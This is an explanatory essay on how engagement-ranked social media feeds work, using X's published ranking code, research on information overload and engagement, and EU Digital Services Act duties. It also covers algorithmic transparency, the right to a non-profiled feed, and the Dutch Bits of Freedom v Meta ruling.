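# Algorithmic transparency and user control over social media feeds as remedies for overload

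## How a ranked feed works and how it can overload people

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X. Software called a recommender system selects and orders the posts. Twitter, which became X in 2023, began with a chronological feed, which showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. Several platforms still offer one, but they usually open on a feed with engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by how likely the user is to click, like, reply to or keep watching them.

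Critics say that ranked feeds show people too much material, keep them scrolling longer than they meant to, and influence them in ways they cannot see. Some remedies leave platforms in charge of their software but give users information about it and some control over it. How much each remedy can achieve depends on which part of the system it applies to.

### From candidate posts to a feed

X is the easiest large platform to examine because it has published much of its code, first in March 2023 and in several versions since. The documentation for its May release (X, 2026) describes how a post reaches the "For You" feed.

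The system starts by fetching the user's recent history (likes, replies and shares) and the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts, some from a store of recent posts by followed accounts and others from a search of the whole platform. For the search, one neural network turns the user's history into a string of numbers, another does the same for every post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the version of the code that X released in 2025 and reported that it gathers about 1,700 candidates. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from blocked or muted accounts.

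Next comes prediction. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates for each surviving post the probability of fifteen things the user might do with it. Liking, replying, reposting and lingering are on the list, and so are pressing "not interested", muting the author and reporting the post. (Using personal data to predict someone's behaviour in this way is, roughly, what EU law means by profiling.) The system then boils the fifteen probabilities down to one number:

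$$S = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight the platform gives it. Likes and replies have positive weights; blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the probabilities are forecasts, which can be more or less accurate, while the weights are the company's judgement of what each reaction is worth.

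X changes the weights its ranking gives to different actions. In the 2023 code a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted for as much as 27 predicted likes. X published its working weights on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like"). According to Li and Gao, that month's figures cut the reply weight to 5.0. Mick, a user who goes through every release, conveyed his reading of later figures in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, which put the weight on "not interested" at −55.72 by early December, against 0.708 for a like.

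After scoring the posts, the system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and selects the highest-scoring posts. It then checks them for spam and violent material before showing them to the user with advertisements in between.

The system adds each like or reply to the history it uses to make predictions for the user's next visit. It also learns from what users reject. Facebook's *Building a Better News Feed for You* (2016) told users that hiding someone's story signals less interest in hearing from that person in future. But the ranking has already influenced the responses the system learns from. People click items near the top of a list, so a highly ranked post gets clicks partly because of its position, and those clicks then count in the post's favour.

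*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this loop in an experiment. Participants saw a ranked list of news articles, clicked on one and could also highlight it, which stood in for liking or sharing. Each click raised the article in the list that later participants saw. In the neutral version, every click counted the same and everyone shared one ranking. In the other version, a highlight gave the article a large bonus, and left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning participants had largely separate rankings. Participants in this second version clicked on more extreme articles, and the choices of left and right moved further apart. The proposed explanation is that people with extreme views highlight more often, which makes their choices more visible to moderates on their own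 side. The experiment switched on both features together, so only the accompanying simulations can separate their effects, and it recorded clicks rather than opinions.

### Five posts in two orders

In an invented example, Ana opens her feed and the system has five candidate posts to rank. It predicts only three reactions, with weights of 1 for a like, 10 for a reply and −20 for "not interested".

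| Post | Age | Like | Reply | "Not interested" | Score | Place by score | Place by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commentator she follows insults a politician | 3 hours | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1 | 4 |
| Cooking clip by a stranger | 6 hours | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 | absent |
| Friend's holiday photo | 5 minutes | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.48 | 3 | 1 |
| Colleague's long article | 1 hour | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.002 | 0.36 | 4 | 3 |
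| Local paper on a road closure | 20 minutes | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 5 | 2 |

The insult scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.12 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.85. It ranks first even though Ana is less likely to like it than three of the other four posts, and more likely to press "not interested" on it than on any other. The 12% chance that she will argue back outweighs both. The road closure may be the only post that changes her day, but it comes last because people read such notices without reacting to them.

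With Ana and the posts unchanged, cutting the reply weight from 10 to 4, roughly the proportion by which X cut its own, lowers the insult's score to 0.13 and puts it in fourth place. The holiday photo ranks first with 0.36.

Time order needs no predictions. It puts the photo first, then the road closure, the article and the insult, and it leaves out the stranger's clip because Ana does not follow the stranger. But it is biased toward accounts that post often. If the local paper posted thirty times an hour, its posts would fill thirty places near the top, and the colleague's article would be far below them.

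### Four different complaints

People who say that feeds are "too much" may mean any of several things, and a cure for one can aggravate another.

Overload here means receiving more material than a person can or wants to process. Excess use means spending more time on a platform than the user says they want to. Either can easily occur without the other. A reporter who follows 3,000 accounts may be overloaded within ten minutes of waking and still wish she had more time to read everything. Someone with forty friends who rarely post can lose an evening to videos that appear one at a time and take little effort to follow.

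Complaints about unwanted material concern content. Ana may not want insults in her feed, even if it has only five posts. Manipulation is the hardest problem to define. It includes ranking that exploits a person's weaknesses or slants what they see to serve someone else's ends. It also includes dark patterns, which are interface designs that deceive or manipulate users or impair their free choice. A feed can manipulate people even when it shows them very few posts and they welcome all of them.

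### Measuring overload

Researchers usually borrow their definition of overload from the study of information systems, where it means that the input to a system exceeds its capacity to process it. *Quantifying Information Overload in Social Media and its Impact on Social Contagions* (Gomez-Rodriguez, Gummadi and Schölkopf, 2014) applied this definition to Twitter, using data from July to September 2009 that covered 5.7 million active users, 318 million tweets and 1.8 million retweets. The data's age is an advantage because Twitter sorted every feed in time order in 2009, which let the researchers reconstruct what was in each user's feed at any given moment.

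They modelled the feed as a pile that users read from the newest tweet down. They could not see which tweets people read, so they used retweets as a sample of what users read. Below about 30 incoming tweets an hour, the chance that a user retweeted any given tweet stayed roughly constant. Above that rate, it fell in proportion to the incoming rate raised to the power −0.65. In this upper range, doubling the incoming rate cuts the chance of retweeting each tweet by about 36 per cent, so total retweets rise by only about 27 per cent.

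At about the same point, the average delay before retweeting stopped shrinking as the flow increased and began to lengthen. Beyond about 100 followed accounts (the same 30 tweets an hour), users kept retweeting nearly the same small set of sources even as they followed more people. About 10 per cent of active users were over the threshold, and they produced 45 per cent of all retweets.

So overload in 2009 affected heavy users, who had largely brought it on themselves by following more people than they could read. This inference is weak in one respect, because the study compares different people who receive posts at different rates, and someone who follows a thousand accounts may always have meant to read only some of the posts. A falling response rate is evidence that attention ran short, but not that anyone minded. Surveys provide some evidence that people did mind. In one that Gomez-Rodriguez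 and colleagues cite, two thirds of Twitter users had at some point felt that they received too many posts, and over half had felt the need for a tool to filter out irrelevant ones.

### Ranking as an early remedy

Facebook presented its ranking as such a tool when it explained its News Feed to reporters in August 2013. According to the announcement, quoted in *Facebook reveals changes to its newsfeed ranking* (Chaffey, 2013), an average of 1,500 potential stories from friends, followed people and Pages awaited each visit, and "most people don't have enough time to see them all". Facebook therefore gave priority to about 300. Scientific American's *Why is THAT in my News Feed?* covers the same briefing but gives 1,500 as a median per day rather than an average per visit. For people with many friends and Page likes, the number could reach 15,000, according to *Organic Reach on Facebook*, a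 page the company had online in 2014.

If the daily figure is the right one, the typical user received about 62 stories an hour around the clock, twice the rate at which Twitter users had begun to fall behind. The 300 selected stories a day come to about 12 an hour. This comparison is weak evidence because it spans two platforms, but it suggests that the problem was real and that selection on this scale could relieve it. Any proposal to switch ranking off therefore needs to account for the other 1,200 stories.

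Ranking was meant to reduce overload, but two of its features later caused trouble. First, it measured interest by reactions from the start. The Next Web (2013) reported that a share counted for more than a like, and a like for more than a click. Second, it originally sorted a limited set of stories. In 2013, Facebook ranked stories from people and Pages the user had chosen, whereas in 2023 X's system took about half its candidates from accounts the user did not follow, according to Li and Gao. Ranking a limited set leaves the user less to read, but when the system draws on an entire platform, the feed has no end and ranking becomes a plausible cause of excess use.

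### Why engagement can diverge from what people want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that even a platform that wanted only to make its users happy could go badly wrong, because it would infer what people want from what they do. The paper sets aside the common explanation for bad feeds, which is that platforms earn money from attention and do not care whether users enjoy themselves.

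Their analogy is a party host who puts out a bowl of potato crisps. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves crisps and kindly refills it, while the guest is hoping that somebody will take it away. The host's reasoning would have been sound if the bowl had held salad.

In the model, each user has two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the item on the screen. "System 2" looks ahead, and its preferences count as the user's real ones. After each item, system 1 wants another with probability $p$, and if it does, the user continues automatically. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this property of the content its moreishness. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to continue. System 2 gets an average value $\bar v$ from each item while its interest lasts, and its interest survives each item with probability $q$. Viewing an item also means giving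 up $W$, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

A visit therefore has two phases. During the first, system 2 is interested. This lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and each yields a net gain of $\bar v - W$. During the second, system 2 has had enough but system 1 keeps going, for $p/(1-p)$ items on average, each of which costs $W$ and yields nothing. Adding the phases gives the expected benefit $S$ (no relation to the ranking score above) and the expected session length $T$:

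$$E[S] = \frac{\bar v - W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If the benefit would be negative, the user foresees this through system 2 and stays away altogether. The term $p/(1-p)$ represents excess use.

Let $\bar v$ be 1.5, $W$ be 1 and $q$ be 0.9. With no moreishness ($p = 0$), a session lasts 10 items and leaves the user 5 units better off. Raising $p$ to 0.8 lengthens the session to 14 items but cuts the benefit to 1. At $p = 5/6$, the session reaches 15 items and the benefit is zero. If $p$ rises any further, the user quits, so engagement climbs steadily with $p$ and then collapses. If the platform instead keeps $p$ at 0 and improves the content so that interest lasts 14 items on average, the benefit rises to 7. A platform that looks only at session length records the same 14 items as it did at $p = 0.8$, so it cannot tell whether the longer session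 made users better or worse off.

Moreish content can benefit users in this model. If an item's value rises with its moreishness, from 1.5 at $p = 0$ towards 1.9 as $p$ approaches 1, the user does best at $p = 0.5$, with a benefit of 6. Beyond that point, engagement keeps rising while the benefit falls. The benefit is gone by about $p = 0.9$, where a platform maximising session length would settle.

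For convenience, the theory assumes that items arrive as independent draws and that users know what an average visit is worth to them. It also treats the reflective self as the real one. Someone who thinks an idle hour of videos was exactly what they wanted will object, and the same objection applies to any definition of excess use that relies on what people say they want. The useful part is the narrower claim that behaviour within a session cannot show whether use is excessive. Kleinberg and colleagues note that even a well-meaning browser plugin would end up favouring engagement, as the platform does, if it re-ranked a feed from the user's activity alone.

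Evidence from live feeds fits the theory. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had 715 X users fill in a standard questionnaire on 19 basic values, then compared each person's "For You" feed with the feed of accounts they followed. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to users' readiness to engage with what they disagree with. Users may still have wanted to see some of these posts, since people sometimes choose to read views they oppose.

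Researchers disagree about what replies indicate. Epstein's group argues that weighting replies heavily helps fill feeds with provocation, while Li and Gao treat replies as slow, thoughtful engagement and a sign of quality. In Li and Gao's collection of tweets about the 2024 US election, among tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0 per cent of engagement for low-credibility sources and 46.4 per cent for high-credibility ones. Both interpretations can be right about different replies, but a predicted reply adds the same amount to a post's score whether the user is about to say thank you or start an argument.

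### The remedies

Disclosure rules require platforms to publish their main parameters, the criteria that matter most in a recommender system, but do not change the ranking. A non-profiled feed drops the personal predictions, though it may still rank posts by general popularity. A chronological feed orders posts by time instead of by score, and large experiments have tested its effects on people. Filters, feedback buttons and written instructions let users remove candidate posts or adjust the predictions within the platform's own system. Feeds built by users and third parties replace the platform's ranking rule with someone else's. For example, in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot interview people about the feed they wanted on the network Bluesky and then built it. Binding design rules go further and change the feed for everyone, including users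 who never open a settings menu.

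## Disclosure of ranking criteria

The broadest disclosure rule for feeds is Article 27 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, which applies to all online platforms except those run by small companies. Paragraph 1 requires a platform with a recommender system to set out the system's main parameters in its terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have for changing them. Paragraph 2 requires the platform to explain why it suggests certain information to a user, including at least the most important criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

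According to *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* (2026), a guide by lawyers at Freshfields, the duty does not require a platform to list every parameter or publish how it weights each one, and search engines need not put the description in their terms. Freshfields advises companies, so one would expect it to read the duty narrowly, but the wording of the article supports its reading on weights. The article asks for reasons, and a platform can explain why replies matter more than likes without publishing a number.

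A description that omits the weights can hide large changes in the ranking. The platform might accurately tell Ana that it predicts whether she will like a post, reply to it or press "not interested", and that replies count most among the positive reactions because the platform wants to encourage conversation. If the platform then cut the reply weight from 10 to 4, the insult would move from first place to fourth in her feed, but the description would still be accurate, so reading it would not alert Ana to the change.

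Reviglio and Fabbri, in *Navigating the Digital Services Act*, compared what Instagram and TikTok disclosed about their recommendations in October 2024. Instagram published system cards, which its owner, Meta, also uses for Facebook. Each card is a web page that describes in some detail the signals that influence one kind of recommendation, such as short videos or the Explore page. TikTok described its parameters on a help centre page. Neither platform let users adjust these parameters, though both offered keyword filters and the feed without profiling that the DSA separately requires.

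Both companies linked to the descriptions from their terms instead of including them, which Reviglio and Fabbri thought might breach Article 27(1). The placement matters because the DSA also obliges platforms to inform users of significant changes to their terms, and a company that keeps its ranking criteria on a help page could argue that it may change them without telling users.

### Layers of transparency

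The description in the terms is only one layer. Other parts of the DSA add more, and some platforms volunteer further information.

| Layer | What it contains | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation beside a post | A reason or two for showing that post | Any user, while reading |
| Terms and system cards | The main parameters of a whole feed | Users who go looking, journalists, consumer groups |
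| Source code | Processing steps, filters, sometimes weights | Programmers |
| Published audits and risk assessments | An auditor's opinion, and the platform's own account of the risks it creates | Researchers, campaigners and other patient readers |
| Data access | Non-public data and internal explanations | Regulators and approved researchers |

Ordinary users can easily use only the top two rows, which are the least detailed. Most of the detail is in the lower rows, and users benefit from it only if someone else works through it for them.

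### What explanations do for users

In the best-known study of disclosure, *Reasoning about Invisible Algorithms in News Feeds* (2015), Eslami, Rickman, Vaccaro and colleagues built a tool that showed 40 Facebook users everything their friends had posted beside the posts that had appeared in their feed. Of these users, 25 had not known that Facebook filtered their feed.

Participants were often surprised and angry at first, particularly about missing posts from family and close friends. Some had assumed that a friend who disappeared from their feed had chosen to exclude them. By the end of the session, most were fairly content with Facebook's selection. In a follow-up two to six months later, they were about as satisfied as before, but reported feeling more in control and using Facebook more actively.

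That result is awkward for anyone worried about overload or excess use, because participants felt better about a feed that was as full as ever and engaged with it more. The study was also small and had no comparison group, so some of the change may have come from spending a session thinking about their friends rather than from knowing about the ranking. And a 2015 finding about who knows that feeds are ranked is unlikely to hold for people who have grown up with TikTok.

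Rader, Cotter and Cho's *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency* (2018) reports an online experiment that tested several ways of explaining Facebook's feed. All of the explanations made participants more aware of how the feed worked and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control it. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's choices were correct or sensible. This fits with how ranking works, since a user can know that a platform predicts replies without knowing whether its prediction about them was any good.

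Explanations also have to be true. Facebook and TikTok voluntarily provide them beside individual posts, although the DSA requires this only for advertisements. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) used automated accounts to check TikTok's "Why this video" explanations. They found the reasons generic and sometimes impossible, such as past comments by an account that had never commented. Users who adjust their behaviour in response to such explanations are worse off than if they had ignored them.

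A more recent attempt at disclosure is aimed at people who post instead of people who read. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in August 2026 X introduced a way for users to check their posts for restrictions. (Shadowbanning means limiting the reach of someone's posts without telling them.) *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (Begeek, 2026) judged the tool useful in principle but hard to read in practice. It mostly supplies aggregate statistics in raw data files, and users who are comfortable with those could probably have understood the source code too.

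### What X's code reveals

When Twitter first published its code in March 2023, its owner Elon Musk promised that anyone interested could use it to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". Bekavac and Mayer tested that promise on the September 2025 version. At about 615,000 lines, the code was too long to read in full, so they started with the part that assembles the finished timeline and traced each decision backwards until they reached either something they could inspect or something X had not published.

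Tracing the feed's paths through X's released code led to 13 dead ends. The ranking model was missing. The code named 30 weights for different reactions but set them all to zero, with the real values stored elsewhere. Grok, X's own language model, could label posts as spam, "slop" or low quality, but the release contained neither its instructions nor any definition of the labels. Some posts could enter an internal list of "evergreen" content that gave them extra routes into people's feeds, but the release did not explain how X chose these posts.

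Even incomplete code can reveal details that a short list of criteria would leave out. If an author had paid for a blue checkmark, the 2023 versions of X's code multiplied their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, X had removed those multipliers or left them in code that no longer ran, and instead passed the author's checkmark status to the ranking model as one input among many. This is a step backwards for disclosure, because journalists can report a fixed multiplier, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the model's use of the checkmark raises or lowers a post's score.

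The 2025 code also included a label for each post's political leaning. A programmer commented in the code that the label served only to gather statistics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no part of the ranking that used it. They also found code, switched off by default, that would log how many left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral posts X had served to each viewer. Such logging is not strictly a ranking criterion, so users would be unlikely to learn of it from a description of ranking criteria.

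Code can also mislead. X had left parts of the 2023 system in the repository, including references to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Someone who found those lines could have accused X in good faith of suppressing its rivals, even though the 2025 feed no longer called that code. Bekavac and Mayer counted 36 such settings and admit that they would have reported them as live if they had not checked which code runs.

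In January 2026, X released a rewritten system in a new repository, xai-org/x-algorithm, which their audit does not cover. At first, it was less informative than the 2023 release in an important respect. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, X left out the weights "for security reasons" and also withheld any information about training data. In May, X added a small pre-trained model, so outsiders could run retrieval and ranking from start to finish, though not with the model that ranks the real feed.

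The August release was the largest improvement because, as Antipov reported, it included the code that filters posts as well as the weights. *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the release, lists what remained unpublished, including the live model's trained parameters, the instructions for the language model that classifies posts, and several cut-offs for harmful content. The guide is not authoritative, but its list agrees with the gaps that Bekavac and Mayer found in the older code.

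Outsiders now know the weights $w_k$ in the scoring formula, so they can tell which reactions X rewards. The 2025 code did not reveal this. They cannot calculate the probabilities $p_k$ for a real user, and they still cannot tell how much a paid checkmark counts or why a particular post reached Ana.

### Audits, risk assessments and data access

The DSA does not require any platform to publish its code, but Article 37 requires each very large online platform to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. This category covers platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the European Commission has designated for extra duties. The audit covers the platform's duties under the DSA, including Article 27, and ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

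Article 42 requires the platform to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its own assessment of the risks its service creates and an account of what it has done about them. The platform may remove confidential information from the public versions, so the public may learn that an auditor who saw the weights judged the description of them adequate, without seeing the weights themselves. The platform also chooses and pays the auditor. Bekavac and Mayer cite other researchers' warning that, without concrete methods, such exercises risk becoming "audit-washing".

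Article 40 gives regulators more direct access by letting them demand an explanation of the design, logic, functioning and testing of a recommender system. Under Article 72 the Commission can go further and order access to a platform's databases and algorithms. Freshfields notes that requests under Article 40 must be necessary for checking compliance, and that regulators must weigh them against trade secrets, security and users' privacy.

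Researchers can request non-public data by applying to the national regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base. They must show that they are independent of commercial interests, need the data and can keep it safe. The Commission's detailed rules for this procedure, adopted as a delegated act under the DSA, have been in force since 29 October 2025. The research must concern systemic risks, which include harm to people's physical and mental wellbeing, so a study of excess use could qualify. Article 40 does not mention source code, but Bekavac and Mayer see nothing in it that excludes code, and they present their 13 dead ends as a list of things to request.

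An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that auditors can draw on independent researchers' findings. This would make auditors somewhat less dependent on the companies they examine, but it requires platforms to give researchers access, which X had not done.

### The December 2025 decision against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) describes three breaches. X sold its blue checkmark in a way that deceived users and exposed them to scams. Its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough and did not work reliably. X also obstructed researchers' access to public data.

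The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) calls all of these breaches of transparency obligations, but none concerned how X ranks its feed. The checkmark fell under the DSA's ban on deceptive design (Article 25), the archive under its rules on advertising (Article 39), and the researchers' complaint under Article 40(12), which covers data already public on the platform. The decision did not apply Article 27. Bekavac and Mayer confirm that ranking was absent from both the decision and the preliminary findings of July 2024, which the Commission issued before hearing X's defence.

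X had 60 working days to tell the Commission what it would do about the checkmark, and 90 to remedy the other two breaches, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. Both periods ended in the first half of 2026.

The breach over researchers affects the feed indirectly. Researchers can test a platform's description of its ranking by collecting public posts and comparing what people see with what was available. If a platform blocks this, outsiders have to take its published criteria on trust. The Commission treated the checkmark as a misleading badge, but according to the 2023 code, it was also a way to buy reach.

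### Objections and replies

Engineers may object that a modern feed has no list of criteria to disclose. X states in its documentation that it has removed every hand-built feature from its ranking and that a transformer determines relevance from each user's history. A researcher told Engadget that such systems are moving beyond even their engineers' understanding. If so, any list of criteria in the company's terms would be simplified and possibly false.

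X's ranking formula uses predictions from a learned model that the company cannot read, but people at X decide which reactions to predict and how much each is worth, and those decisions fit on one page. A company can also test how the learned part responds to different factors. To measure the effect of paid verification, Bekavac and Mayer propose scoring matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. A platform could do the same with a post's age, its length or its author's follower count, and publish the factors that change scores the most. That would give a definite meaning to the "most significant" criteria in Article 27 of the Digital Services Act. The results would be averages, though, and would not explain why a particular person saw a particular post.

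Labels from a language model are harder to audit. The model may give the same post different labels on different runs, so even an auditor who has the model's instructions and trained weights might fail to reproduce a past decision. Bekavac and Mayer conclude that auditors would also need the stored labels.

People also tend not to read terms of service. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join an invented social network. The students spent an average of 51 seconds on terms that would have taken at least 15 minutes to read, and 98 per cent missed a clause that demanded their first-born child as payment. Users are unlikely to read a paragraph on a feed's main ranking parameters any more carefully.

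The usual reply is that only a few people need to read the published criteria, because a consumer group or a regulator can compare them with the platform's behaviour and complain on everyone's behalf. This works only if the description is specific enough to be proved wrong. A promise to show "posts we think you will find interesting" is too vague to support a complaint. If Article 27 does not require platforms to publish weights, much depends on how strictly regulators enforce its requirement to give reasons for the criteria's relative importance.

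The hardest objection to answer is that outsiders cannot verify a platform's description of its ranking. No one outside X can confirm that the code it publishes is the code it runs. Settings can also differ between test groups, so two users' feeds may be ranked differently at the same time. In 2023 Musk expected the algorithm to change every 24 to 48 hours, but the original repository has had two substantive updates since its first release.

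In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code and invite third parties to confirm that the live system matched it. On 25 July IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) ("Musk pushes to open-source all of X, says only full transparency can earn trust") reported that X had not yet named any auditors or explained how they would work. The code release of 13 August included the weights, but publishing them does not provide outside confirmation that the live system uses them.

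Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026), in *Open Platform Field Experiments*, distinguish three things that outside researchers lack: knowledge of how a platform's system works, data on what it does, and the ability to change it and observe the result. Published code helps with the first. Data access under Article 40 can help with the second, and regulators can already demand both. If a platform states in its terms that it ranks by predicted replies, its code, settings and logs for a sample of users would together be enough to check the claim. The platform retains the ability to change the system and can experiment on its feed at any time. Outside researchers who want to know how a different ranking would affect people have mostly had to wait for an invitation or find a workaround.

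## The right to a feed without profiling in EU law

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling. This goes further than making them publish the criteria behind a feed, which does not change the feed itself. Meta announced such an option for Facebook and Instagram in 2023. Most disputes since then have been about whether people can find the option and whether it stays on once they choose it.

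### What counts as profiling

The Act takes its definition of profiling from Article 4(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as their preferences, interests, behaviour or location. In *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026), the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, describes a profiled feed as one from a system that learns from what people like, interact with or spend time on.

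A feed can use personal data without profiling anyone. The list of accounts Ana follows is personal data, but a feed that shows their posts newest first only carries out her instruction and estimates nothing about her. Predicting how likely she is to answer an insult is profiling because it estimates her behavior. It is less clear whether a feed of videos popular in her town profiles her. Such a feed uses her approximate location, and the definition of profiling does not settle how finely a platform may sort people by place or language before the sorting counts as evaluating them.

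### How the provisions fit together

Article 38 requires very large online platforms and search engines to provide at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. Applying the rule to each system matters on an app like Instagram, which ranks the home feed, its short videos (Reels) and the comments under a post.

Article 27(3) governs the switch. Where several options exist, users must be able to select and change their preferred one at any time, with a control that is directly and easily accessible from the part of the interface where the ranking happens. EDRi's *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026) argues that this means somewhere like the top of the feed, and that a platform falls short if people have to search through numerous settings. (EDRi, or European Digital Rights, is a Brussels-based association that campaigns for civil rights online.)

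Article 25, the ban on dark patterns, covers how platforms present the option to turn off profiling. According to the Act's recitals, the ban applies whether a platform materially distorts users' choices "on purpose or in effect", so a regulator does not have to prove intent. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that a design may still point users towards choices they might have missed, provided it leaves them free to decide. The article also excludes practices that the GDPR or EU consumer law already covers, and lawyers will dispute the scope of that exclusion.

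Each provision would be easy to evade without the others. A platform bound only by Article 38 could put the non-profiled option at the bottom of a settings page and reset the user's choice every morning, while Article 27(3) alone would allow it to offer a free choice between two profiled feeds.

Smaller platforms may not have to offer users any choice of feed. Golunova (2025) explains in *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* that the accessibility duty applies to online platforms generally, but only the very large ones must provide an option without profiling.

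| Duty | Very large platform | Smaller platform with several feeds | Smaller platform with one feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a feed without profiling (Article 38) | Yes | No | No |
| Make the choice easy to find and change (Article 27(3)) | Yes | Yes | No choice to make accessible |
| Avoid dark patterns (Article 25) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A platform with 20 million users in the EU and a single engagement-ranked feed only has to describe the feed's main parameters. If it voluntarily adds a chronological tab, it must also keep that tab easy to reach. This creates a slightly perverse incentive not to add one, though it is probably weak compared with the commercial reasons for adding or omitting a tab.

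### Why the feed need not be chronological

Time order is the simplest way to comply with Article 38, and Meta chose it for its home feeds, but the article does not mention it. When the rule took effect in August 2023, TikTok announced that people who switched off personalisation would see videos popular in their area and around the world in the main feed, and that only the feed of followed accounts would be in time order. According to EDRi, YouTube tied its non-profiled option to the setting that records which videos a person has watched.

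A popularity feed can keep more of the usual ranking than its users may expect. The scoring formula uses profiling in the personal probabilities $p_k$. A platform could replace each of these with the average user's probability of the same reaction and leave every weight $w_k$ unchanged.

Suppose the platform scored Ana's five posts this way, with the original weights of 1, 10 and −20. If average users reply to the insult 10 per cent of the time and otherwise react to it as she does, it scores 0.05 + 1.00 − 0.40 = 0.65. The cooking clip scores 0.50 if other people like it as much as she does. Perhaps one stranger in a hundred would like her friend's holiday photo, so its score drops from 0.48 to about 0.01. Ana's feed without profiling would still open with the insult but would lose her friend's photo, and Article 38 does not prohibit this. Since the candidates come from the whole platform,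 the feed would not run out either.

The right to a feed without profiling protects people from one method of selecting content. Its effect on overload or excess use depends on the method the platform uses instead.

### *Bits of Freedom v Meta*

In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom joined EDRi and two other groups in a complaint to Coimisiún na Meán on behalf of an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram, according to EDRi's *Ireland investigates Meta for breaching the DSA* (2026). Bits of Freedom also asked Meta directly to respect users' choice of feed. Meta refused, talks failed, and in September Bits of Freedom sued in Amsterdam, using a fast Dutch procedure for urgent interim orders. In its summons, Bits of Freedom described Meta's profiling systems as largely secret and incomprehensible to users, but it sought a working way to opt out of them rather than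 an order that Meta disclose how they work.

Both apps already had chronological feeds. Bits of Freedom (2025) objected that Meta had hidden them behind a logo, that users who switched lost direct access to features such as private messages, and that the app went back to the profiled feed the next time they opened it. Facebook called its version "Feeds" and, as EDRi points out, did not describe it further.

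On 2 October 2025, the District Court of Amsterdam ruled that making people choose the non-profiled feed "again and again" was incompatible with the text of Article 27(3). Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the court's reasoning at length. Because choosing that feed takes a deliberate step, the court found it implausible that someone who merely moves to another section of the app means to undo the choice. It also found that repeated choosing caused choice fatigue, in which people give up a preference because they are tired of restating it, and held that this infringed users' autonomy and therefore Article 25. Someone who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to switch feeds 3,650 times a year, not counting moves between sections.

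Article 27(3) does not explicitly require that a user's choice last. But according to an official summary from Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch state's publication service, the court held that a preferred option is persistent by definition, so the platform must keep it until the user changes it. A platform could argue that it complies as long as users are free to switch "at any time", even if they must do so daily. The court's reading is surely better, because an option that lapses whenever the app closes is closer to a temporary view than to a setting.

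The court ordered Meta to preserve a user's choice of feed when the user moved between sections or closed and reopened the app or website. It also ordered Meta to make the non-profiled option directly and easily accessible in the places where the court had found that it was not: the home page of Instagram's Android app, Reels on Instagram, and the home page and Reels on Facebook. The court cited as a model Meta's own comment sections, where users could click on "For you" or "Latest". Meta had two weeks to comply, after which it would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of non-compliance, up to €5 million.

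Meta had argued that any measures should lapse after the Dutch parliamentary election on 29 October, and that the changes would take six to twelve months. Fabbri infers that the company did not intend to comply, because the order would have expired before the work was finished. That may be too harsh, since defendants routinely make inconsistent arguments. But Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, 96 days after the ruling, so its estimate was plainly too high.

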